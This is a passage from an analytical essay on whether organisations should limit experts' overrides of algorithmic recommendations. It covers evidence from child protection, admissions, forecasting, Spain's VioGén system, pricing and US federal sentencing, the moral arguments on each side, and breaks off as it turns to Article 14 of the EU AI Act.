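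The evidence on racial disparities is just as mixed. Lee and colleagues report that a later study by Cheng and colleagues found that Allegheny's screeners reduced the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a lenient default and set harsher bail when the defendant was Black. Removing overrides would have widened the racial gap in Allegheny and probably narrowed it in Kentucky.

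### Admissions without a right answer

University admissions officers also combine a score with other evidence, but we can't count their good and bad overrides because nobody can check afterwards whether they chose correctly. An applicant may deserve a place for academic promise, for musical talent, or because the university wants students from a wider range of backgrounds.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the score an admissions officer sees affects who gets in. Their experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict admission, one on the university's decisions from a single earlier year and the other on decisions from two. The models used the same method and the same kinds of information, and were about equally accurate. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score,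 from 1 to 10, the officers would see.

The two models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. For about one in five applicants, the scores differed by three points or more. Among applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect didn't grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened.

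The data rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so even a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment shows that the scores did not dominate the decisions, though they may have made a difference to some people.

It is also unclear why the score affected the officers so little. They may have ignored it, or they may have used it as a rough guide while giving more weight to essays and recommendation letters. The university presented the score as a way to decide which applications to read early or more closely, never as a recommendation or a cut-off. The officers might have behaved quite differently if they had been told to justify every departure from it.

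A strict rule would have made the choice of model far more important. If the university had let officers consider only applicants with a score of 9 or 10, an applicant with a 9 from one model and a 6 from the other would have been considered or excluded depending on whether the developers had trained the model on one year of data or two. The officers' judgement may be arbitrary too, since another officer might have chosen a different applicant, and the experiment did not measure that. But discretion at least kept the developers' arbitrary choice of training data, made without reading the application, from determining who got in.

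## Partial restrictions and whether experts accept them

An organisation that distrusts free overrides can restrict them without banning them. It can limit the size of a change, ask for a written reason or a second signature, or let staff depart from the model in one direction only. These restrictions block some bad overrides while leaving experts some room to use private information. Staff may also accept them more readily than a strict shortlist, which matters wherever people can ignore a system they dislike.

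Researchers studying business software discussed this choice decades ago. In *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, Silver (1988) pointed out that a program that helps managers decide also restricts them, because it supports only some ways of working through a problem. He called this "restrictiveness" and suggested that designers might choose it deliberately. In his experiment, people tried three programs and ranked them from most to least restrictive. The rankings were broadly similar but differed a good deal from person to person, so a limit that one buyer barely notices may irritate another. Silver (1990) discussed restrictiveness alongside "decisional guidance", in which the program advises users instead of limiting them. Chu and Elam (1990) added "induced restrictiveness", in which software can steer people towards one way of deciding without forcing them, much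 as a form does when it opens with malaria already ticked.

### Small changes to a forecast

If a model forecasts sales of 100 coats and a bounded adjustment limits changes to 10, the buyer can enter anything from 90 to 110. This prevents her largest mistakes and may also make her more willing to use the model.

Many professionals don't use models at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31 per cent used algorithms to make clinical predictions. Experiments the same researchers ran in 2015 suggested a reason. Participants chose whether to rely entirely on an algorithm's forecasts or entirely on their own. Most chose the algorithm if they knew nothing about its record, but they were much more likely to choose human forecasts after watching the algorithm make mistakes, even when they had seen it do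 better than the human. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". People tolerated the algorithm's smaller mistakes less than the human's larger ones, perhaps because they expect an algorithm always to make some errors but believe a person could get everything right.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. They point out that the 2015 work, often cited as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general, concerned people who had seen an algorithm err. But anyone who uses a model at work will see it err before long, so aversion is probably the more common problem for doctors and buyers.

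Dietvorst and colleagues then tested whether letting people change the forecasts would help. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory, with an average age of 22, to predict how 20 real school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale of 100. Participants saw nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same nine facts, and the researchers told participants that its predictions were off by 17.5 points on average. Most participants then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $5. A second experiment put the same choice to 816 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, with a smaller bonus and tighter limits. The share who chose the model was:

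| Changes allowed to the model's predictions | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 points each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 points each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 points each | not tested | 68% |
| Any size, but only 10 of the 20 | 73% | not tested |

The differences between the limits of 10, 5 and 2 points could easily be due to chance. A change of two points can hardly correct a model that is typically off by 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to fix it. They changed the predictions by less than they were allowed to, by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 points under the three limits.

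People are also more willing to use another person's predictions when they can adjust them. In a further experiment, the researchers offered some people a model's predictions and others the predictions of another person. Letting people change the predictions by up to 5 points raised the share who chose the model from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose the other person from 21 to 41 per cent.

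In the first two experiments, people who could change the model's predictions made smaller errors than people who couldn't, but only because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, all 818 online participants had to use the model for their first ten predictions. The researchers assigned them to accept the model's predictions unchanged, to change them by up to 10 points, or to change them freely. The unchanged predictions were significantly more accurate than those of people who could change them freely, and about as accurate as those of people who could make limited changes. People who could make limited changes were as satisfied as those who could make any change, and both groups were more satisfied than people who could make none.

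Participants then saw their results and chose a method for ten more predictions. In every group, more than 80 per cent chose to use the model in some way. The average error was 17.9 points for people who made limited changes, 18.2 for people who left the model alone, 20.3 for people who changed it freely and 24.5 for people who relied on themselves. Because participants picked their own methods, some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But the researchers had assigned people to be offered either limited or free changes, and those offered limited changes made smaller errors overall.

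In these experiments, bounded adjustment got people to use the model but did not clearly improve on its accuracy. A firm that could require its staff to follow the model would have lost no accuracy, though its staff would have been less satisfied. That conclusion depends on the participants having no private information. If the coat buyer knows that a rival has closed and that she will sell 180 coats instead of the 100 the model predicts, an adjustment limit of 10 leaves her forecast 70 short. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

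### Reasons and second signatures

A hospital might let clinicians override a model only if they write down why or a colleague agrees. Either requirement makes overriding more work, so clinicians will probably do it less often. Whether their decisions improve depends on which overrides they stop making.

In the earlier example, the expert's 100 overrides lower the number of right decisions from 850 to 835, because she is right in 40 of them and the model would have been right in 55. If a form deters her from 60 of these overrides at random, she is right in about 16 of the other 40 and the model would have been right in about 22, so the total rises to about 844. Random deterrence can reduce the loss, but the total exceeds 850 only if the form deters mostly bad overrides. If she is right in 25 of the remaining 40 and the model would have been right in 13, the total is 862.

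A written reason might well have that effect. A clinician with private information can state it in a few words, such as "waded through floodwater", while one with only a hunch has less to write. But a tired clinician at the end of a night shift may accept a malaria diagnosis just to avoid the form, even if she knows something the model doesn't. The form also leaves a signed record only when she disagrees with the model. She doesn't have to explain why she followed a wrong recommendation, so she may feel safer agreeing. A hospital could counter this by sometimes asking for reasons when clinicians agree, too.

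There is little direct evidence on either requirement. The closest comes from Allegheny County's child-protection hotline, where De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners still made some useful overrides even though they needed a supervisor's approval to close high-scoring reports. But the study had no comparison group of screeners who could override high scores without approval, so we can't tell from it how many good or bad overrides the rule prevented.

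### Raising a risk score but not lowering it

Allegheny's rule makes it harder to treat a child as safer than the score suggests. Spain goes further in VioGén, the system its police use to assess how likely a man is to attack the same woman again. The police introduced it in 2007 and now use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, officers answer 35 questions, including how severe the abuse was and whether the man has access to weapons. The software uses the answers to assign a risk level, and women at the highest level get 24-hour police protection.

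The present version, VioGén-2, dates from October 2024 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). The rules for using it, in the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025 and set four levels: low, medium, high and extreme. After a complete assessment, officers may raise the level if signs that the form doesn't cover convince them that the woman needs more protection. The rules don't give them the power to lower it, although a later reassessment can produce a lower level. Each level has mandatory protective measures, and officers may add others.

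The condition for raising a level allows for broken-leg cases, but not for officers who would simply weigh the listed facts differently.

A one-way rule makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose failing to protect a woman in danger is 50 times as bad as protecting a woman who didn't need it. Lowering a level is then worthwhile only if officers are right more than 50 times out of 51, or about 98 per cent of the time, while raising one is worthwhile if they are right more than once in 51. This calculation leaves out the limits on police time. If officers raise many levels, each woman at the higher levels may get less protection.

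The rule can prevent mistakes like the one in an earlier court case. In 2020 Spain's National High Court ruled against the Interior Ministry for poorly protecting a woman who had reported her husband. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), the algorithm had rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded it one level lower, as "not appreciated", without making further enquiries. The 2025 rules also abolished that bottom level.

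The power to raise a rating helps only if officers use it. Spanish police were sceptical of the algorithm at first, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), but the BBC cites a 2014 study in which officers accepted its rating 95 per cent of the time. Officers could raise a rating by hand well before the current rules, The Markup reported in *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022).

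In January 2025 a woman named Lina reported her ex-partner to the police in Benalmádena, Spain. Her risk rating was medium, which called for a follow-up within 30 days. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her ex-partner. An officer's doubts about a rating could matter in a case like this, though one death can't show how well the system works. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers about how officers use the tool, so it is unclear whether they raise the right ratings or whether the ban on lowering them makes women safer.

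### Room to change a price

Firms have better data on limited discretion in pricing. Phillips, Simsek and van Ryzin (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, studied a lender that offered car loans only through dealers. The lender listed an interest rate for each type of loan, and dealers could change it within limits for individual customers. Their changes raised profits by 8.9 to 11.3 per cent compared with charging the listed rates.

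The list itself was poor, however. Using national sales data, the researchers calculated the profit-maximising rates and estimated that these would have earned about 20 per cent more than the dealers did. An earlier version of the study put the gain at up to 27 per cent, according to Columbia Business School's *Dealing in Data* (2014). No lender charged the calculated rates, so customers might not have reacted as the researchers estimated.

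The researchers recommend combining an optimised price list with narrower limits on what dealers may change. That seems sensible, but the study doesn't show how much dealers would improve on a good list. Phillips himself expects negotiation to add much less value once a firm has used its data to set prices well.

Local knowledge doesn't always help. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (Liang, Wang and Li, 2024) analyses a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let store managers set prices. The chain is large and Chinese (Gies College of Business, *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue*, 2024). The managers began changing prices after two months and tended to raise those of expensive drugs, which significantly reduced sales and revenue. Less experienced managers and those whose stores had little competition did the most damage. Lower revenue doesn't always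 mean lower profit, since a store that raises a drug's price earns more on each unit it still sells.

In follow-up laboratory experiments, participants also raised prices, and they raised them more when they had to click to see how price affected demand. Repeated decisions with immediate feedback reduced the bias. A rule that allowed only price cuts would have prevented the pharmacy managers' mistakes, but Zalando's managers worked under such a rule and cut some prices far too much.

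Firms can also try to reduce bad overrides without restricting experts' choices. At the Spanish fashion retailer Zara, software recommends price cuts for clearance sales, and one manager per country makes the decision. A pilot in 2008 raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent, but managers often ignored the software when Zara introduced it more widely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (*Believing in Analytics*, 2023) found that in the winter 2010 sales, managers accepted 61.0 per cent of the software's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 per cent in countries with franchises.

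Managers often overrode the software by cutting a price that it would have left unchanged. Before Zara had the software, they had cut the price of anything that looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale, and they seem to have kept the habit. The longer a product's stock was likely to last, the more often they overrode the recommendation. But the aim was to maximise revenue, which sometimes means leaving stock unsold.

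In summer 2011 Zara began showing managers the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise. This had no detectable effect. A year later it added each manager's own figure for the same week and product group in the previous year. Franchise managers' acceptance rate for the recommendations then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers in the other countries. The revenue measure had apparently meant little to them without a comparison.

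Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so anything else that affected only the franchises in 2012 could explain part of the rise. Franchise managers who had followed the software least increased their use of its recommendations the most, by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most decreased theirs by 4.7 points. Some of that contrast is probably chance, because people with extreme results in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, which fits the pilot's result but doesn't prove that following the software more often was the cause.

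### How people get round limits

A limit can block some overrides and also change the ones people still make. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) tested a rule that banned small changes to a forecast and allowed large ones, the reverse of bounded adjustment. Earlier research had suggested that small changes waste effort and may reduce accuracy.

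The participants forecast demand for products that were sometimes on promotion. Some could not make small changes to the system's forecasts, others received advice to adjust them only for promotions, and a control group had neither the ban nor the advice. Goodwin and colleagues report that the ban reduced unnecessary changes but also discouraged useful ones and led people to make others too large, which damaged accuracy. The advice encouraged better use of the system, but people often ignored it, and it did not improve accuracy either. Surprisingly, participants found the advice less acceptable than the ban.

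Such a ban can make a change larger. Suppose a shop forbids changes of fewer than 10 coats, and the buyer wants to raise a forecast from 100 to 106. She can leave it at 100, which is 6 below her own estimate, or enter 110, which is 4 above it. If she wants to be as close as possible to her estimate, she will enter 110.

Experts can work around other limits too. A manager who may cut a price by at most 10 per cent a week can still take 34 per cent off in four weeks. Staff who can't change a model's output may be able to change its inputs. VioGén's rules let officers complete the form as often as they need before the police report goes to court, for up to 72 hours, so that they can replace "don't know" answers with better information. An officer who thought a rating was too high could try to lower it by changing a doubtful answer. There is no evidence that officers do this, but if one did,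 the file would show only that the officer had accepted the system's rating.

Workarounds make it hard to judge a restriction by how often staff comply. If officers answered doubtful questions with the rating in mind, a 95 per cent acceptance rate would understate how much their own judgement affected the ratings. If buyers replaced many small changes with a few large ones, a firm would count fewer overrides while its forecasts got worse. The firm would do better to measure the accuracy of the final forecasts and check whether changes cluster just outside the forbidden range.

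Short experiments may also overstate the benefits of a limit. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments made 20 predictions each, so they had much less time and reason to look for a way around the rule than a buyer who works under the same limit for years.

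## Moral arguments for and against restricting experts

Even a restriction that works as intended stops an expert from doing what she thinks is right for someone else. The usual justification is that the people affected get better decisions. Another is that they are treated more equally. Critics object that a restriction may rule out options without anyone being accountable for it, and that people have a right to a decision-maker who can act on everything relevant about them.

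### Better decisions for the people affected

The argument from outcomes has three premises:

1. Decisions such as diagnoses and sentences should serve the people they affect.
2. Restricting experts reduces the number of wrong decisions.
3. An expert's professional freedom matters only as far as it serves those people.
4. Therefore, organisations should restrict experts.

A diagnosis is meant to benefit the patient, but a criminal sentence also affects victims and anyone the defendant might harm later, and these people want different things. Someone has to decide how to weigh their interests before anyone can count wrong sentences. This complicates the argument for restricting judges but doesn't defeat it. Judges with full discretion weigh the same interests case by case, often without explaining how, while a commission that writes a rule has to choose a weighting that others can see and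 criticise.

Whether restricting experts reduces wrong decisions depends on how they are restricted. Zalando gained nothing on average by blocking all of its managers' overrides. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people labelling pictures did better with strict shortlists than with lenient ones, but they didn't test doctors or other specialists.

A change in conditions can also undo a list's benefit. In the invented example of a three-diagnosis list, coverage was 93 per cent, and clinicians diagnosed 88 per cent of patients correctly with the list and 80 per cent without it. Suppose floods cause an outbreak of leptospirosis and coverage drops to 70 per cent. If clinicians still pick the right diagnosis 95 per cent of the time when it is listed, their accuracy with the list falls to 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67 per cent, which is below the 80 per cent they achieve without it. The list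 stops helping once coverage falls below 0.80 / 0.95, or about 84 per cent.

A defender of the list can reply that outbreaks are unusual. The list gains about 8.4 points in normal times and loses 13.5 in the outbreak, so it is better overall unless outbreaks take up more than about 38 per cent of the time. A hospital could also suspend the list if it noticed the drop in coverage. The objection is therefore a reason to require monitoring of the restriction rather than to rule it out.

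Rare diseases are a harder problem because they are always present. Unaided clinicians probably also miss them more often than common ones, but a clinician held to a strict list cannot diagnose a disease it omits. The hospital can give rare diseases their own cut-offs, which makes the lists longer, or count harm to these patients more heavily. Either way, it has to decide how much accuracy for most patients to give up so that a few have a chance of being diagnosed.

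### Whether experts lose their skill

Restriction could also reduce accuracy in the long run if experts lose the skills they need when the model fails. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres used the system on some days and not on others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

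The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but it could have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures almost doubled. Even with the AI on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests the patients or the workload may have changed.

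A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using the AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The margin of error includes a moderate loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish study's main estimate. The seven less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards, allowing for differences between patients, they did about as well as at the start.

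The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, and called that result an early signal. The Norwegian results make the signal look weaker.

In both studies, the endoscopists could ignore whatever the system marked, so the studies tested advice with free override. If such advice erodes skill, that counts against free override as well as restriction. A strict shortlist might erode skill more, because clinicians would get less practice at thinking of diagnoses that aren't on the screen. But it might erode it less, because they would still have to compare several diagnoses instead of just accepting one.

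A loss of skill would also make restriction look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues point out that AI may do well in trials partly because the doctors working without it have got worse. In their data, AI seems to raise the detection rate from 22.4 per cent without it to 25.3 per cent with it, but the rate was 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. Similarly, clinicians who had spent ten years choosing from lists might do badly without them, and a hospital could wrongly conclude that they had always needed the lists.

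### The value of professional freedom

Many professionals would reject the premise that their freedom matters only as far as it serves others. The best argument against it is that restricting experts' options can force them to be dishonest. A clinician who is sure that her patient has leptospirosis, but has to choose between malaria, dengue and typhoid, must sign a diagnosis she believes is false. Patients may not want a doctor who does that, even if the system gives them better care on average.

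The hospital can easily solve this problem by letting her record her disagreement without changing the treatment. If she still objects, it is presumably because she thinks the treatment is wrong for the patient, which is again a concern about outcomes.

### Equal treatment and the sentencing guidelines

Restriction might be worthwhile even if it leaves the number of errors unchanged:

1. Cases that are alike in every relevant way should end alike.
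2. When experts have discretion, the result depends partly on who decides the case.
3. Restricting experts reduces that dependence.
4. Therefore, there is a reason to restrict experts, whatever happens to the number of errors.

The American federal courts provide a good test because judges first had discretion over sentences, then had to follow guidelines, and later could treat those guidelines as advice. A 1974 study found that a defendant sentenced to three years by one judge could have received twenty from another. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, called such unchecked power "terrifying and intolerable". In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines required judges to sentence within a set range, with limited exceptions.

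In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that the mandatory federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial and made them advisory. Two years later, further rulings made it easier for judges to sentence outside the guideline ranges. A commission wrote these ranges, not a model, but the change shows what happens when a limit on experts becomes a recommendation.

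Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, measured differences between judges using courthouses that assign cases at random. Before *Booker*, a defendant who got a judge one standard deviation harsher than average served 2.6 months longer than one with an average judge. After the 2007 rulings, the difference was 5.3 months. The published version, Yang (2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and reports that differences between judges doubled. The mandatory guidelines had reduced these differences but not removed them. Yang cites an estimate that the expected gap between two judges' sentences fell from 4.9 months just before the guidelines to 3.9 months in their first years.

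Differences between judges kept growing under the advisory system. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) measured the spread between the harshest and most lenient judges in 30 cities. The average spread rose from 18.2 percentage points just after *Booker* to 23.7 after the 2007 rulings and 27.6 after 2011. In the last period, the spread was 63.8 points in Philadelphia and 6.9 in Oklahoma City.

This is strong evidence that discretion leads to different outcomes in similar cases, but more equal sentences are not always better. Suppose two defendants each deserve two years, and a mandatory rule gives both five. With discretion, one judge gives two years and another gives five. The sentences are less equal, but one defendant is better off and the other no worse. Something like this may have happened after *Booker*. A critic quoted by Law360 argued that the growing differences came mostly from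 judges trying to give more lenient sentences than the overly severe guidelines recommended.

Someone who values equality can reply that the defendant sentenced to five years still has a legitimate complaint, since she differs from the other defendant only in which judge she was assigned by chance. On this view, the best remedy for a severe rule is a milder rule, which would help both defendants. That reply is convincing if someone is likely to change the rule. If not, judges who depart from it may be the only protection defendants have. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75 per cent of federal district judges thought the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best, and 3 per cent preferred the mandatory one, though one would expect judges to like having discretion.

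Restricting one group of decision-makers can also shift power to another. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence, and Yang found signs that their decisions depended on who the judge was. Two similar defendants can therefore get different sentences even if every judge follows the rules. A hospital would have the same problem if its shortlists depended on how carefully a nurse had filled in the record.

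### Differences between racial groups

Equal treatment between groups also matters, and there is conflicting evidence on how *Booker* affected it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Sentencing* (2017) found that Black men received sentences 19.1 per cent longer than those of similar white men in 2012–2016. Using revised methods, the Commission (2023) put the difference at 13.4 per cent for 2017–2021. Among men who went to prison it was 4.7 per cent, so much of the gap came from the decision whether to imprison.

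Those figures don't show whether discretion caused the gap. An earlier analysis by the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that the gap had widened between 2003 and the years after the 2007 rulings. *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) likewise found that Black defendants received two months more in prison than white defendants after *Booker*.

Starr and Rehavi objected in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) that most studies look only at sentencing and take the charges as given, although prosecutors may already have treated Black and white defendants differently. They followed cases from arrest onwards and separated the effect of *Booker* from existing trends. According to their summary in the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013), they found no evidence that racial disparity had increased. The Commission's researchers defended their own approach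 in *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing* (2013).

Over a longer period, while judges had more discretion, the racial gap in average sentences fell from nearly three years in 2009 to less than six months in 2018, according to *The Declining Significance of Race in Criminal Sentencing* (Light, 2021). These averages aren't adjusted for differences in offences or charges, so they can't show that discretion narrowed the gap, but they make it hard to argue that discretion must widen it.

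Rules can produce group differences too. RAND's *Federal Criminal Sentencing* found that Black defendants' sentences were about 19 months longer on average in 2006–2020, and that demographic factors and elements of the guidelines together accounted for nearly 17 of those months. Much of the gap might therefore remain even if judges always followed the guidelines. The case for restricting judges is much stronger as a way to reduce differences between judges than as a way to reduce differences between racial groups.

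A shortlist would probably equalise results less than a sentencing range does. Two clinicians given the same three diagnoses can still choose differently, and two hospitals with different models may give the same patient different lists. Lists that do make results more uniform also make mistakes more uniform. If one clinician misses a patient's leptospirosis, a second might catch it, but not if both have to choose from the same list and leptospirosis isn't on it.

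### Who is answerable for what the list leaves out

Suppose the patient with leptospirosis dies after the clinician picks malaria from a list that omits the right answer. The argument from responsibility says that something has gone wrong here besides the death:

1. A person is answerable only for what she could have avoided.
2. An expert who must choose from a list can't avoid missing an answer the list omits.
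3. So she isn't answerable for missing it.
4. Someone should be answerable for serious mistakes about people's lives.
5. Therefore, organisations should not make experts choose from a list unless someone else is answerable for what it omits.

Philosophers have disputed the first premise since Harry Frankfurt attacked it in 1969. In a case like Frankfurt's, a man decides to murder someone and does. Unknown to him, a device in his brain would have made him do it if he had hesitated. He couldn't have avoided the murder, but he still seems responsible because he made the decision himself and the device never intervened.

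The same reasoning applies to a careless clinician who picks malaria without reading the notes, and would have done so with all sixteen diagnoses in front of her. The list made a correct diagnosis impossible, but it doesn't excuse her carelessness. Frankfurt's objection gives no reason, however, to blame a careful clinician who recognises leptospirosis and can't enter it, since the list stopped her.

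A theory of responsibility that doesn't rely on avoidability leads to the same conclusion. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based their account of "meaningful human control" on work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, as Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI*. On this view, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons for and against the action. With a strict list, the careful clinician's thinking responds to the news about the floodwater, but the process that produces the recorded diagnosis does not. Liu and Xu conclude that a system undermines meaningful control if it prevents human decisions from taking effect.

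One could instead argue that she was able to avoid the mistake, perhaps by phoning a supervisor, ordering a blood test or refusing to use the system. If those options are realistic, she shares some responsibility for not using them, but then the list is not really strict. If she would lose her job for using them, it seems unfair to blame her for not doing so.

People may blame her anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled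 the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but the automation had also made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

A strict shortlist could put a clinician in a similar position, since the record would show her name next to "malaria". But free override can too, perhaps more easily. If a hospital lets clinicians override the model but gives them two minutes per patient, it can blame them for every wrong recommendation they accept. If a strict list leaves out leptospirosis and the hospital keeps a record of the list, it can't plausibly say that the clinician should have chosen leptospirosis.

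One could therefore reply to the whole argument that responsibility can move to whoever set the list. A hospital that chooses 95 per cent coverage knows in advance that about five patients in 100 will have a diagnosis the list omits. It could have chosen longer lists, so it meets the avoidability condition better than the clinician does.

The reply works if somebody accepts that responsibility. In practice, one company may have built the model, a committee may have chosen the coverage, and a manager may have decided to remove the "Other" button, so each can blame the others. None of them made a decision about this patient, so they can explain to her family why they accepted a 5 per cent risk, but not why anyone thought she had malaria. Still, families often get no better explanation when an unaided clinician misdiagnoses a patient. A hospital answers most of the argument if it names the person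 responsible for the list and agrees in advance to compensate patients it fails.

### A decision-maker who can act on any reason

The last argument concerns the relationship between the person who decides and the person affected:

1. When someone makes an important decision about a person, that person has a right to a decision-maker who can act on any relevant reason.
2. A strict shortlist prevents the expert from acting on some relevant reasons.
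3. Therefore, a strict shortlist wrongs the people it is used on, even if it improves decisions on average.

Three patients help to test this. Ana has leptospirosis and tells her clinician about the floodwater. Her clinician diagnoses it correctly but can't enter the diagnosis because it isn't on the list. Ben also has leptospirosis, but his clinician would have missed it even without the list. Carla has malaria, which is on the list, and gets the right treatment.

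Ana has the strongest complaint. She gave the clinician the decisive fact, and the clinician understood it, but it did not change the decision. An argument from outcomes includes the harm the system did to her, but allows gains for other patients to offset it. Under the argument from individual judgement, those gains don't settle what the hospital owes her.

The argument is harder to accept in Ben's and Carla's cases. It implies that the list wronged them too, because their clinicians couldn't have acted on every reason that might have come up. But Ben lost at most a small chance, and Carla lost nothing she is likely to care about. If the right matters only when a clinician has a reason she can't act on, it protects patients like Ana, and an exception for such cases would satisfy it.

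The right to a decision-maker who can act on any relevant reason is also too broad. Maximum sentences stop judges from acting on some reasons for a harsher sentence, and few people think this wrongs anyone. In a more modest version, people have a strong claim to be heard by someone who can change the decision, but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh this claim.

That claim seems stronger in court than in a hospital. A sentence expresses a judgement about what a defendant did and deserves, so it matters whether the judge could consider the defendant's circumstances. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's mandatory death sentences partly because they didn't allow for consideration of the individual's character and record, although it has not required such consideration for most prison sentences. A diagnosis makes no such judgement about the patient. Most patients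 want to be cured more than they want their doctor to have discretion, and many would choose the more accurate system if they knew the accuracy figures.

Hiring is somewhere in between. No one considers what is unusual about the 380 applicants whom the recruiter's filter discards, but a recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon would not consider most of them properly either. Discretion allows experts to respond to individual reasons but does not guarantee that they will. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study, for example, had discretion but usually asked the defendant no questions.

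### Pilots and the off-switch

Defenders of strict shortlists point out that people already accept similar restrictions on pilots. In normal operation, the computers on many modern airliners prevent a pilot from banking too steeply or flying so slowly that the aircraft stalls. Passengers don't usually think this insults the pilot or deprives them of individual judgement.

The comparison supports some restrictions better than others. An airline pilot almost never has a good reason to stall the aircraft, so blocking that action does very little harm. The three-diagnosis list blocks thirteen diagnoses, and for seven patients in 100, one of those thirteen is correct. A closer medical equivalent of the flight system would be a drug pump that blocks a dose ten times the safe maximum. A flight computer also measures the speed and angle that determine whether the aircraft will stall, whereas the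 diagnostic model has no information about the floodwater.

A designer could make the comparison fit better by removing only diagnoses that are almost certainly wrong. That would address most of the moral objections, but the lists would still be long and so help clinicians less.

Straitouri and colleagues, who use the pilot comparison in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, concede that restricting experts in normal operation doesn't mean experts should be unable to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. How large a concession this is depends on who may use the switch and when.

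If clinicians can switch the list off for any patient whose case they consider extreme, the list is lenient, with an "Other" button that is harder to reach. Ana's clinician could then save her. But the results would again depend on how well clinicians can tell when to leave the list, and a strict list is meant to avoid that dependence. The switch would also bring back the moral crumple zone, because a hospital could blame a clinician for not using it.

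The hospital could instead use the switch only for whole periods, such as an outbreak or a database failure. It could check the lists against recent confirmed diagnoses and suspend them when coverage fell below the break-even point, which was 84 per cent in the example. The designer would still control coverage in normal times, but this would not help Ana, whose case is unusual on an ordinary day.

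Either switch is useful only if clinicians can still work without the list. On Flight 447, the computers lost reliable speed readings and stopped protecting the plane against stalling, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom practised. A hospital that relies on an off-switch would therefore need its clinicians to diagnose some patients without the list even when it is working. If the list is as good as its designers hope, those patients will get slightly worse care so that others are safer when the list fails.

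## Legal duties to allow overrides, and control over the options

A hospital that wants its clinicians to choose from a strict shortlist also has to check whether the law allows it. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 14 of the 2024 AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for filtering job applications and many medical devices that use AI, but not a shop's forecasts of coat sales.

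### Whether Article 14 permits a strict shortlist

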